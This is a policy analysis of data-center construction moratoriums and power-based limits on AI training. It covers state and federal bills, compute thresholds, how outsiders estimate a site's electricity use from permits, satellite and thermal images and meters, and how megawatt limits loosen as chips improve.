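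The density test in the second definition separates AI hardware from ordinary servers without requiring anyone to inspect what the computers are doing. AI developers pack chips close together so they can exchange data quickly, which concentrates electricity use and heat. One eight-chip H100 server uses up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a rack with two of them can exceed 20 kilowatts. Many conventional data centers, which store files or host websites, spread the same power over far more racks and cool them with air. A 30-megawatt site of that kind would fall outside the second definition.

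An owner could keep each rack under 20 kilowatts by putting only one H100 server in it, but this would take more floor space and longer cables. The owner would also have to install weaker power connections, because the test covers what the site is "designed or equipped" to deliver. The liquid-cooling criterion covers the densest new systems, which air cannot cool. The test also covers some sites that were not built for AI. A bitcoin mine that submerges its machines in liquid would count as an AI data center if it exceeded 20 megawatts, and so would a large scientific supercomputer, because the bill has no exemption for research.

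The rule on connected sites adds together everything on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected" land. Without it, a company could build two 15-megawatt halls on opposite sides of a road and call each a separate data center. The phrase "otherwise connected" is hard to interpret. The rule covers a campus if a shared power line or a private road counts as a connection. If a fast data cable counts, the rule could cover buildings many miles apart that train one model together, but it could also join unrelated sites, since nearly every data center has a data cable to somewhere. New York's order refers only to the same or contiguous sites, which is narrower and easier to apply.

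The ownership rule would similarly stop a developer from dividing a campus between two shell companies. A site includes everything that one entity owns or operates, together with anything belonging to its parent, its subsidiaries or other companies under common control. The number of occupants doesn't matter, so a landlord with six tenants drawing 5 megawatts each has a 30-megawatt site. The rule works less well when two unrelated landlords on neighboring plots each own 15 megawatts and rent all of it to the same AI company. If the tenant runs the servers itself, it "operates" both halves and the total is 30 megawatts. If each landlord runs the servers as a cloud service, the bill would probably treat the plots as two sites, each below the threshold.

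Construction and upgrading of a covered site could not "commence or proceed", so work on a half-finished data center would have to stop, which is stricter than either New York measure. "Upgrading" seems to include replacing old chips with faster ones, though the bill doesn't define the word. The Department of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's energy use and could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections, but the bill sets no fines.

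The moratorium has no fixed end date and would last until Congress passed laws ensuring that the government approves AI products before release, that workers share in the gains from AI, and that new data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, among other conditions. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. This last requirement probably matters most in practice, because it lets Congress decide when its own conditions have been met, instead of leaving courts to decide whether a law really "ensures" that AI benefits workers.

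### Limits counted in chips

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had a reporting rule for computing clusters as well as a threshold of 10^26 operations for models. Anyone who acquired a cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second had to tell the government its location and computing power. At 10^15 operations per second per H100, such a cluster would need 100,000 chips and about 140 megawatts. But the order counted operations of any precision, and an H100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast, so 50,000 chips and 70 megawatts were enough.

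The machines also had to be in a single data center and share a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Network speed is a more direct indicator than rack density or cooling of whether the chips can work on one model. An inspector would need to see the network equipment to check it, and the order relied on owners to report their own clusters. A cluster at the cluster threshold could have completed a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, so the order's two thresholds were roughly consistent.

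At the other extreme, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025. It would require countries to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s fill two servers and draw about 22 kilowatts. Putting both servers in a single rack would bring it roughly to the density threshold in the Sanders bill, but nearly 900 such groups would fit under a 20-megawatt limit.

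The cap is this low to leave unmonitored owners with no useful training capacity. Sixteen H100s would need about 500 years to perform 10^26 operations. Unlike a construction limit, the cap would also apply to chips people already own, so governments would first have to find them. That would be difficult because 22 kilowatts is too little to stand out on most commercial electricity bills.

### What 20 megawatts permits

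A 20-megawatt site has enough power for about 14,300 H100s. At 40% utilization, each chip performs 1.26 × 10^22 operations in a year, so the site could perform 1.8 × 10^26. That is nearly twice the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws on frontier models, and 18 times the EU's threshold. A company could stay under the power limit in Maine's bill and still train a model covered by all three laws.

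The same arithmetic gives the following results for the other limits.

| Power limit | H100s | Operations in a year | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 kW (treaty cap) | 16 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 500 years |
| 1 MW | 710 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 11 years |
| 5 MW | 3,600 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| 20 MW | 14,300 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 203 days |
| 50 MW | 35,700 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 81 days |
| 100 MW | 71,400 | 9.0 × 10^26 | 41 days |

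Among the state proposals, only Virginia's 1-megawatt limit would keep a single site using H100s from reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations within a year. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which would draw about 3 megawatts by the same estimate, so that cluster would have been under every other limit in the states' bills. These figures also assume a single site and one generation of chips. With newer B200s, a 20-megawatt site could perform 2.8 × 10^26 operations in a year, and a developer that can split a training run between sites could combine the operations of several.

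The limits are reasonably designed for their own purpose. A 20-megawatt data center uses about as much electricity as 16,000 American homes and is a large new customer for a small utility. But it is a small site by the standards of AI companies, whose largest training run drew more than five times as much power. A law against dangerous training that borrowed the 20-megawatt threshold from an energy bill would leave out many capable models.

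### What a construction halt leaves running

A halt to construction lets existing data centers keep running. The owner of a 100-megawatt site that opened last year could keep training at a rate of 9 × 10^26 operations a year under New York's order, Maine's bill or the federal bill. The owner could also train more than before by moving chips from serving customers to training. In New York, the owner could probably also replace H100s with B200s if the work needed no new environmental permit.

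A halt on data-center construction restricts growth. The fivefold yearly increase in the computing behind leading language models would be hard to sustain for long without new data centers. If the danger comes from models trained with ten or a hundred times more computing than today's, a lasting national moratorium would delay them, though the effect would start slowly because companies would first use up their existing capacity. It would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model on existing machines, and better algorithms would keep increasing what those machines could produce.

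State measures are weaker in this respect because a model trained in Texas works just as well in New York. The 635-megawatt project near Massena could perform 10^26 operations in under a week if its owner filled it with H100s and used them all for training. New York's pause probably delays the project, which would need state air permits for its 316 diesel generators. But a company that needs that much computing can look for a site in another state.

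A halt on data-center construction would also make any fixed dollar threshold stricter, because GPU rental prices would rise if demand kept growing while supply stayed flat.

To stop training directly, a rule would have to limit what existing sites do. Wisconsin's bill comes closest among the state measures, because it would prohibit operation. A regulator could also order sites to reduce their power draw, or let them run only for approved uses. Each of these limits would affect people who rely on those sites for AI services or other computing, which may be why legislators have preferred to block new sites that nobody uses yet.

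### The argument over moratoriums

Most supporters want a pause for the reasons in New York's order. More than 100 environmental, consumer, faith and community groups sent Hochul a letter urging her to sign the legislature's moratorium, according to Food & Water Watch's *100+ Groups to Gov. Hochul* (2026). The letter's organizer called data centers one of the state's worst threats to affordability and the environment. One supporter quoted by The Real News Network thinks longer moratoriums that require detailed studies are better, because a government that hurries the studies will "get the policy wrong".

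The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* that towns and states can't solve the problem separately. A data center in one town can raise bills across a utility's whole service area, and developers respond to local opposition by moving nearby. The institute mentions a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved to a site across the state line.

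Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez also argue for slowing AI down. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Bernie Sanders), Sanders says Congress is "way behind" in understanding the technology and calls for a pause in its development. In *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), Ocasio-Cortez mentions surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electric bills as harms that have already happened without federal rules.

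Turner Lee and West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that a pause on construction can't replace oversight, and they stress the need to hold companies accountable. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) takes a similar view from the left, describing a halt to construction as a tempting shortcut that gives the public no say in how AI develops.

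The federal bill addresses the complaint about oversight by ending the moratorium only when Congress passes rules for AI products. Companies that want to build would then have a reason to support such rules quickly. This is less convincing because the bill demands so much. Preventing job losses, sharing the industry's wealth and approving every AI product are separate political fights. If Congress can't agree on any of them, it could leave the moratorium in place for years or repeal it without creating any oversight.

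The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the size limits "arbitrary ceilings" that leave the underlying questions about resources unresolved. There is a more targeted alternative for electricity and water. According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, South Dakota rejected a moratorium and passed a law that makes large data centers cover their own costs and lets local governments regulate or block them. If higher bills are the whole problem, charging companies for the grid upgrades they cause seems better than a ban. It would not address worries about the models themselves, because companies that can afford a billion-dollar training run can usually afford the grid upgrades too.

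The article also warns that delay would push investment to China, Europe and the Middle East, and quotes Senator John Fetterman's refusal to "help hand the lead in AI to China". AI Now makes the same argument about neighboring towns. The federal bill tries to address the problem by banning exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws, which at first would mean almost every country. The ban could slow construction in places that depend on American chips, but China also makes its own. The bill's findings cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to a slowdown, but both made their support conditional on other countries joining in, and the moratorium would begin whether or not other countries had joined.

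## What can an outsider learn from a data center's electricity use?

A regulator enforcing a power limit has to know how much electricity a data center uses, and the owner may not want to help. Large AI sites are easy to find because a building that draws hundreds of megawatts gives off the same amount of heat and usually needs rows of cooling machines outside. An outsider can also estimate a site's capacity fairly easily, but will find it much harder to tell what the computers are doing.

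The evidence builds up as a company plans a site, constructs it and switches it on.

| Evidence | Who holds it | When it appears | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land records and grid applications | Local governments, utilities | Usually before construction | Planned size and peak demand |
| Air permits | Environmental agencies | Before operation, if the company applies | Capacity of generators on the site |
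| Satellite images | Anyone who buys them | From land clearing onward | Cooling capacity, usually within a factor of 1.4 |
| Thermal images | Whoever flies over the site | Once machines are running | Which machines are hot at that moment |
| Meter readings | The utility and the operator | After the electricity is used | Energy used, to within about 1% |

### Grid applications and permits

A company that wants grid power has to tell the utility its peak demand, the most it will draw at one connection point, so that the utility can build enough lines and substations. This application is one of the earliest signs of a new site, but the company may later change its plans.

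Applications for power can also understate how much a site is using. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI), announced a data center in Memphis in June 2024 and later named it Colossus 1. By the end of July, local groups knew of a request for 150 megawatts of grid power and opposed it in a letter (Memphis coalition, *Memphis community opposition to TVA and MLGW request*, 2024). The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal utility, approved the request in November (Saad, *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement*, 2024). In January 2025, the first 150 megawatts still depended on a new substation, and the local utility was reviewing a request for another 150 (Mathews, *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty*, 2025).

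The site already had 100,000 GPUs, which would draw about 140 megawatts if they were all H100s, but an observer who saw only those records might have concluded that it was barely running. xAI was generating electricity with gas turbines it had brought in. Pallone (2026), a letter to Musk from the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, counts at least 16 turbines with a combined capacity of 105 megawatts by June 12, 2024, a week after the announcement.

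Air permits fill only part of this gap. A company normally needs one to burn gas or diesel on its site, and the permit documents list the generators and their capacity. Even sites that run on grid power have backup diesel generators. In its *Methodology* for tracking data centers, Epoch AI uses the total capacity of these generators as a guide to peak demand, because operators often install enough to run the whole site in a blackout. This guide is becoming less reliable, since some of the largest AI sites have much less backup capacity than that.

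In August 2024, the Southern Environmental Law Center asked the county health department for the permits for xAI's Memphis site and learned that there were none, according to its *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. Later that month it wrote to the department on behalf of local groups, reporting nearly 20 turbines with a combined capacity of about 100 megawatts (Memphis coalition, 2024). xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, and the county approved it that July.

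County officials said temporary turbines were exempt from air permits. Mississippi's regulators later said the same about turbines parked on trailers, but the US Environmental Protection Agency said in January 2026 that portable turbines do need permits. An AI regulator who relies on air permits therefore depends on how other agencies interpret pollution law.

Grid records will probably miss more of data centers' electricity use in the future. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest projects proposed in 2025 are multi-gigawatt AI campuses, whose developers plan to build and run their own power plants off the grid.

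### Estimating power from satellite images

Satellite images do not depend on anyone filing a form. Free pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs, often more than a year before a site is finished. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better let an analyst count the fans on each cooling unit. Epoch AI then makes two calculations:

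- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from features such as the number and size of its fans, using a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to IT power, of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators.

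At a Google building in Omaha, for example, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document implied almost exactly the same figure.

Most estimates are less exact. Judging by the specifications, a unit's real capacity could be as much as double or as little as half the calculated figure, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI could compare its results with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. It expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI tuned the model partly to fit these comparisons, so errors at other sites may be larger.

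The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and arrived at an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, even though one building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

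Combining sources helps outsiders estimate a data center's power capacity. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, some from direct reports and others from its own models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

A regulator could not simply copy the method. Epoch AI publishes its formulas but does not explain in detail how to interpret the images, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies.

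In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, xAI's second site in Memphis, as the largest AI data center in operation, with about 946 megawatts of IT power. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put a site that Amazon and Anthropic share in New Carlisle, Indiana, slightly ahead at 1,037 megawatts. If the estimate for Colossus 2 is off by a factor of up to 1.4, the site could have anywhere from about 680 to 1,320 megawatts, so it is uncertain which site is larger. An error of that size could change whether a site like this one is found to exceed a limit of 1,000 megawatts, but not a limit of 20 or 50.

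### Thermal images and the turbines at Colossus

Outsiders can use ordinary photographs to see how much equipment a site has and thermal images to see how much of it is on. In spring 2025, aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center showed 35 turbines at Colossus 1, more than twice the number in xAI's permit application. Memphis's mayor said that only 15 were running. The law center then arranged another flight with a thermal camera, which showed that more than 30 were hot. After the law center threatened to sue, xAI removed the turbines that had no permit.

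World Energy reports the center's estimate that the 35 turbines had a combined capacity of 422 megawatts, nearly three times the grid power that the Tennessee Valley Authority had approved. The site probably used less than their full capacity, because operators keep spare turbines and one that appears hot may be running at part load. A thermal image shows how many turbines were running at one moment, which puts an upper limit on their output then but doesn't measure it.

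Colossus 2's data center and main power plant are in different states. The turbines burn gas in Southaven, Mississippi, and the electricity crosses into Tennessee, according to Scientific American. An official who checked only Tennessee's air permits would have missed the turbines. In late January 2026 the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew a drone over the plant for *'A different set of rules'* and found 15 of the site's 27 turbines running without permits. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* gives the 27 turbines' total capacity as nearly 500 megawatts, so 15 of average size could have produced at most about 280 megawatts.

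The most detailed figures came from a lawsuit. Court filings cited by Pallone show that xAI had at least 60 turbines by June 2026, with a total capacity of 1,445 megawatts. In August 2025 a consultant for xAI had told Mississippi's regulators that the company planned to use 16 temporary turbines. Planning documents had pointed to a larger number a year before the court's count. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk's xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025) reported that xAI was considering 40 to 90 turbines for its second site.

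The turbine count is also a rough check on the satellite estimate. If Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.4 applies to Colossus 2, 946 megawatts of IT power means about 1,320 megawatts for the whole facility, slightly less than the turbines' capacity. This agreement doesn't prove either figure, but both could be badly wrong only if someone had misread two quite different kinds of equipment.

### What a meter adds

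Utility meters are far more accurate than images because utilities use them to bill customers. But the utility and the operator hold the readings, and the public rarely sees them. In *Information Is Power*, a 2026 paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maksimov notes that most of the biggest cloud companies publish only one electricity total for the whole company. Amazon's total could combine its data centers with its warehouses and grocery stores. Of 13 major AI data-center operators in a 2024 study that Maksimov cites, only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used.

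A meter at the grid connection also doesn't measure electricity the site generates itself. In Virginia, a voltage disturbance caused 60 data centers to disconnect from the grid and switch to their own generators. This would look like a shutdown on the utility's meters, even if every computer kept working. Inspectors confirming a halt would also need meters on the generators or the gas supply.

A regulator with a complete reading can convert it into operations by reversing the formulas for the cost and energy of a training run:

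- chip-hours = energy ÷ facility power per chip
- most operations possible = chip-hours × peak speed × 3,600

The answer is an upper limit because chips never sustain their peak speed and the site may have used some of its chip-hours for other work. In the earlier example, 10^26 operations on H100s took 97 GWh. An inspector who knows the 97 GWh but not the chip, the number format or the utilization could arrive at any of these totals.

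| Assumption for 97 GWh | Operations |
|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% utilization | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| B200, 16-bit, 40% utilization | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| H100, 16-bit, 100% utilization | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| H100, 8-bit, 100% utilization | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| B200, 8-bit, 100% utilization | 7.9 × 10^26 |

Knowing the type of chip narrows the range considerably. Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia has about 170 megawatts of IT power, according to *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's entry for the site. That is 18% of Colossus 2's IT power. But Huawei's chips do less computing per watt, and the site has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An analyst who compared the two by power alone would overestimate Horinger's relative capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

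The power per chip is also uncertain. The example assumes 1.4 kilowatts, but Epoch AI's factors, which allow more for networking and for cooling on hot days, imply 1.7 to 2.0 kilowatts of site capacity per H100. If average use were only 1 kilowatt per chip, 97 GWh would represent 97 million chip-hours instead of 69 million, though chips that draw less power are usually doing less work.

An upper limit is most useful for ruling sites out. Even at peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, B200s would use about 12 GWh to perform 10^26 operations. An inspector looking for runs of that size could therefore ignore a B200 site that averaged less than 1.4 megawatts over a year.

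At the largest sites, the limit is too high to be informative. The figures for Horinger imply that Colossus 2 is about as fast as 1.2 million H100s. At 40% utilization, it could complete 10^26 operations in two and a half days, about 8% of a month, so the monthly electricity bill could be the same with or without such a run.

### Checking a developer's declared figures

An energy figure is more useful when the developer has declared a number to compare it with. In their study for the European Commission, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators infer chip-hours from the energy used in training, use those to estimate the number of operations, and compare the result with the two estimates the developer would already have to provide. They consider this highly feasible because the AI Act lets regulators request the information.

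They warn that two honest estimates of the same run, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters, can differ by up to a factor of two. They would treat a gap as evidence of non-compliance only if it was implausibly large, such as more than tenfold. A tenfold cutoff could miss a developer that used 5 × 10^25 operations and declared 9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold, because those figures differ by a factor of less than six.

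The source of the energy figure matters at least as much. A developer that wanted to hide half of a training run could report half the chip-hours, half the electricity and half the training data, and all three estimates would match. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a company's own figures cannot detect this kind of fraud, and that direct verification would require access to the hardware. A reading from the utility would be harder to falsify, but it covers the whole site rather than one model. It would work best for a developer that trains a single large model in its own separately metered building.

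### Telling training from other work

A data center's electricity use can show an outsider that chips are working, but not whether they are training a model, answering users' questions or running experiments. Someone other than the owner may also be using the chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that outsiders often do not know for sure who uses a site's computing power, even when they have a good estimate of its size.

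Power use varies with the kind of work. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause together to exchange data, and occasionally stop to save their progress, so the site's demand can jump or drop in less than a second. Inference, by Maksimov's account, draws less power and draws it more steadily, rising and falling with the number of users during the day. In principle, a fast enough meter could distinguish a site that only trains from one that only serves a chatbot.

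Electricity use at real sites is harder to interpret because a large data center can run many jobs at once for several customers, and their fluctuations partly cancel out. Ordinary billing meters, which record use every 15 minutes or every hour, would miss changes that take less than a second. Many large sites have no faster monitoring, so engineers investigating a sudden drop in demand often have to use recordings taken nearby.

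The difference between training and inference is also shrinking. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers for grading, which is the same computation as inference. Generating training data with an existing model is also inference, but its power use doesn't follow the daily cycle of user demand. Experiments are mostly small training runs, so their power use would look like training even if no single run came near a threshold.

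An operator could also disguise training by using batteries to smooth out the swings in its power use, or by running meaningless calculations on the chips during pauses. It would have an innocent reason to smooth its power use. In May 2026 the organization that oversees the reliability of the North American grid issued its highest level of alert about data centers and similar loads, partly because their demand can change so quickly.

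Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that classifying a data center's work from measures such as power consumption is "likely difficult" when a government is trying to hide that work. They think it could be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, because the inspectors could then record the power patterns of known jobs and compare later readings with them. The method still needs development, and there seems to be no public test of it against an operator who is trying to deceive inspectors. For now, a power pattern might justify an inspection, but it would be weak evidence that a company had broken a limit on training.

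### Energy monitoring in proposals for treaties

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes energy monitoring among ten methods for checking whether countries comply with an AI treaty. A country could install devices to measure activity on the grid, or obtain another country's grid data by espionage. According to the paper, someone who knows how much energy reaches a data center should be able to roughly estimate its computing speed, but such coarse readings may reveal only large violations. Detecting unauthorized training runs or smaller sites would probably require more precise measurements.

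They also list ways to evade detection. A government could put a data center inside a power plant, where its consumption would be hard to separate from the plant's own, or build it underground and release the heat into a large body of water. They therefore recommend combining methods so that one covers another's weaknesses, for example by adding customs records, inspections and whistleblower reports.

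Scher and Thiergart would monitor data centers but rely more on tracking chips, because few companies make advanced AI chips and their supply chain is easier to watch than every building in a country. A developer may also be able to train one model across many sites, each too small to attract attention. They mention groups of about 5,000 chips, which would draw around 7 megawatts if they were H100s. Epoch AI generally includes an American site in its survey only if the site will reach roughly 100 megawatts of IT power, and it estimates that the survey covers 46% of the world's AI computing. Remote observation is therefore most reliable for sites that companies don't try to hide.

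### Duties to report energy use

Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model", along with the operations and time used to train it, and to give this information to regulators on request. The requirement also covers models below the threshold of 10^25 operations, so a regulator could use the energy figure to check a developer's claim to be just under it. But because the Act accepts estimates, a developer can calculate the energy from its own count of chips and hours, and that figure would not be an independent check on the count.

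The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centers in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use to a European database every year. That threshold is low enough to include almost any site that could train a large model, but regulators can't tell from a building's annual total which models the operator trained there. Most of the world's data centers are also outside Europe. A developer could comply with both the directive and the rule on declaring a model's energy use without giving regulators any way to connect the declared figure to a particular meter.

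The United States has no equivalent national requirement. In 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, began a voluntary survey of 196 data-center operators in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, D.C. The EIA plans a second survey that will ask about on-site generation, and has said it intends to create a mandatory national survey.

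Maksimov proposes that Congress require the survey. Each facility would report separate energy figures for computers, cooling and on-site generation, and AI data centers would also divide their energy use between training and inference. Separately, federal regulators would make large data centers follow grid reliability standards, which would require them to share real-time consumption data with grid operators.

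This proposal would fill several of the gaps that Colossus 1 exposed. Operators would have to include on-site turbines in their reports and say how much of their power went to training. But the proposal is meant for grid planning and does not include a way to enforce limits on AI. Operators would decide what to call training, and a limit would give them a reason to label reinforcement learning or the production of training data as inference. Maksimov also suggests that the EIA could protect trade secrets by anonymizing and combining the figures before publishing them. An AI regulator would need legal access to the original reports, and inspectors who could compare the operators' labels with what the machines were running.

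## How does a megawatt limit drift, and how can it be avoided?

Inflation and chip shortages don't affect a power limit, but it still loosens over time because each generation of AI chips performs more operations with the same electricity. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew about 22 megawatts, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report that EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, prepared with Epoch AI. A 20-megawatt site full of B200 chips could now do almost four times as much computing as that training run in the same time, about 95 days.

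### Gains in energy efficiency

Leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The same page gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies only 29% a year, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake. The 40% rate fits the two-year doubling time in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) and also appears in Epoch AI's current overview, *AI energy use*.

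The estimate depends heavily on which chips are in the sample. EPRI reports a gain of 40% a year for nine widely used AI chips since 2019, with a confidence interval of 30% to 60%, but only 26% for a broader set of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023. Gains between recent products also vary. The B200 improved on the H100 by the equivalent of 27% a year, while Google's sixth-generation TPU improved on an earlier version by 67% in just over a year.

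The table shows what a fixed limit would allow after five years. It starts from B200s running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization.

| Chips and yearly gain | 20 MW, operations in a year | 50 MW, operations in a year | Time for 20 MW to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200s today | 2.8 × 10^26 | 7.1 × 10^26 | 128 days |
| After five years at 26% | 9.0 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 41 days |
| After five years at 40% | 1.5 × 10^27 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 24 days |
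| After five years at 52% | 2.3 × 10^27 | 5.8 × 10^27 | 16 days |

The 52% rate is EPRI's high scenario. It combines a 33% yearly gain from better chips with a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training, which doubles efficiency once during the five years. EPRI doubts that developers would get the full doubling, because less precise numbers can make training less effective or lower utilization. The gain is also hard to repeat, since Epoch AI notes that common number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and have little or no room to shrink further.

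Better cooling adds less. The industry's average PUE (facility power divided by IT power) fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022, but it cannot go below 1, and Google already reports 1.1. Epoch AI usually assumes 1.4 for a site at peak load. An operator that improved from 1.4 to 1.1 could fit 27% more computers under the same facility limit, and any further improvement could add at most another 10%.

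A fixed dollar limit loosens at a similar pace. Over five years, a fixed megawatt limit loosens 5.4-fold at 40% a year, compared with 6.4-fold for a dollar limit at Epoch AI's rate of 45% a year, not adjusted for inflation. The two differ more from month to month. GPU rents rose sharply in early 2026, which would have tightened a dollar limit, but a megawatt limit doesn't tighten this way because chips don't become less efficient after they go on sale.

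A power limit also drifts only when someone installs new chips. Epoch AI found that developers typically stop training the largest models on a leading chip about 3.9 years after its release, so the capacity of a capped site would probably rise in steps. A ban on upgrades, like the one in the federal moratorium bill, would prevent those increases at existing sites. The ban would need to define "upgrade" carefully, because an owner replacing a failed four-year-old server may be able to buy only a faster one.

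To keep the permitted computing constant, a regulator could divide the limit by 1.4 each year. After five years, a 20-megawatt limit would fall to 3.7 megawatts, and a 50-megawatt limit to 9.3. Limits that low would also cover many ordinary data centers that have nothing to do with AI. A limit in H100-equivalents would avoid this problem, but inspectors would have to count chips instead of reading a meter.

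### Training for longer

A developer can make up for a power limit by training for longer. Half the power for twice as long gives the same total:

operations = power × time × operations per unit of energy

Developers have made this trade-off without any legal pressure. OpenAI used about 70 times as much computing for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, but the cluster was only six times as fast, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. GPT-4's run lasted 95 days, compared with 15 for GPT-3, and its chips ran at 33% of their peak speed, compared with 20%.

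Lengthening a training run becomes less worthwhile the longer it gets, because hardware and algorithms improve in the meantime. If a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, a run of T years has to start T years before that date, with the chips and methods then available. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g, the useful computing is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that hardware price-performance grows 1.35-fold a year and that each year algorithms need a third as much computing for the same result. Then g is ln 1.35 + ln 3, or 1.40, and the best length is about 0.7 years.

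This matches Epoch AI's median estimate of 8.6 months (90% interval: 6.1 to 14.2 months). Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *The Longest Training Run*, put the best length at less than three months for a developer that cannot upgrade its hardware during a run. The newer estimate gives less weight to growing budgets, because developers can add chips during a run if they do the engineering.

Several recent large runs lasted between 90 and 120 days, so a developer under a power cap could make its runs two to three times as long, up to 8.6 months, before extending them further became counterproductive. In that time, a 20-megawatt site with B200s could perform 2.0 × 10^26 operations, and a 50-megawatt site 5.1 × 10^26. Those are the practical limits for one site of each size with today's chips, as long as competition continues.

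A general halt would weaken this restraint. If algorithms stopped improving and only hardware progressed, at 35% a year, the best length for a training run would rise to 3.3 years. The 20-megawatt site could then use 9.5 × 10^26 operations to train one model. Algorithms would probably keep improving to some extent, but a long halt would still need to limit each run's duration or energy use as well as the site's power.

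### Splitting a run between sites

Many people in the field have assumed that a large pre-training run needs one contiguous cluster. *From Chips to Grids*, a 2026 study by the European think tank interface, still links progress in AI to delivering very large amounts of power to a single cluster. If a run did need a single cluster, a power limit on each site would also limit each model.

In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov reject the assumption. They designed a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable would connect the sites in a ring. About 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs, working at 30% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic,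 would perform 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, roughly 100 times as many as xAI used for Grok 4.

Every site would hold a full copy of the model and work through its share of each batch of training data. The sites would then combine the changes they had computed, called gradients, and apply the same update to every copy before starting the next batch. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Sevilla and Troynikov put that size at 1.1 billion tokens for this run. The full data set of 2,000 trillion tokens would therefore take 1.8 million updates, with about 4.8 seconds for each.

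They allowed the exchange to take at most 5% as long as the computing, or about a quarter of a second. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending the gradients of a model with 72 trillion parameters takes another 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take only five days longer.

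The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for the switches. That is less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centers, which would house another $150 billion of servers.

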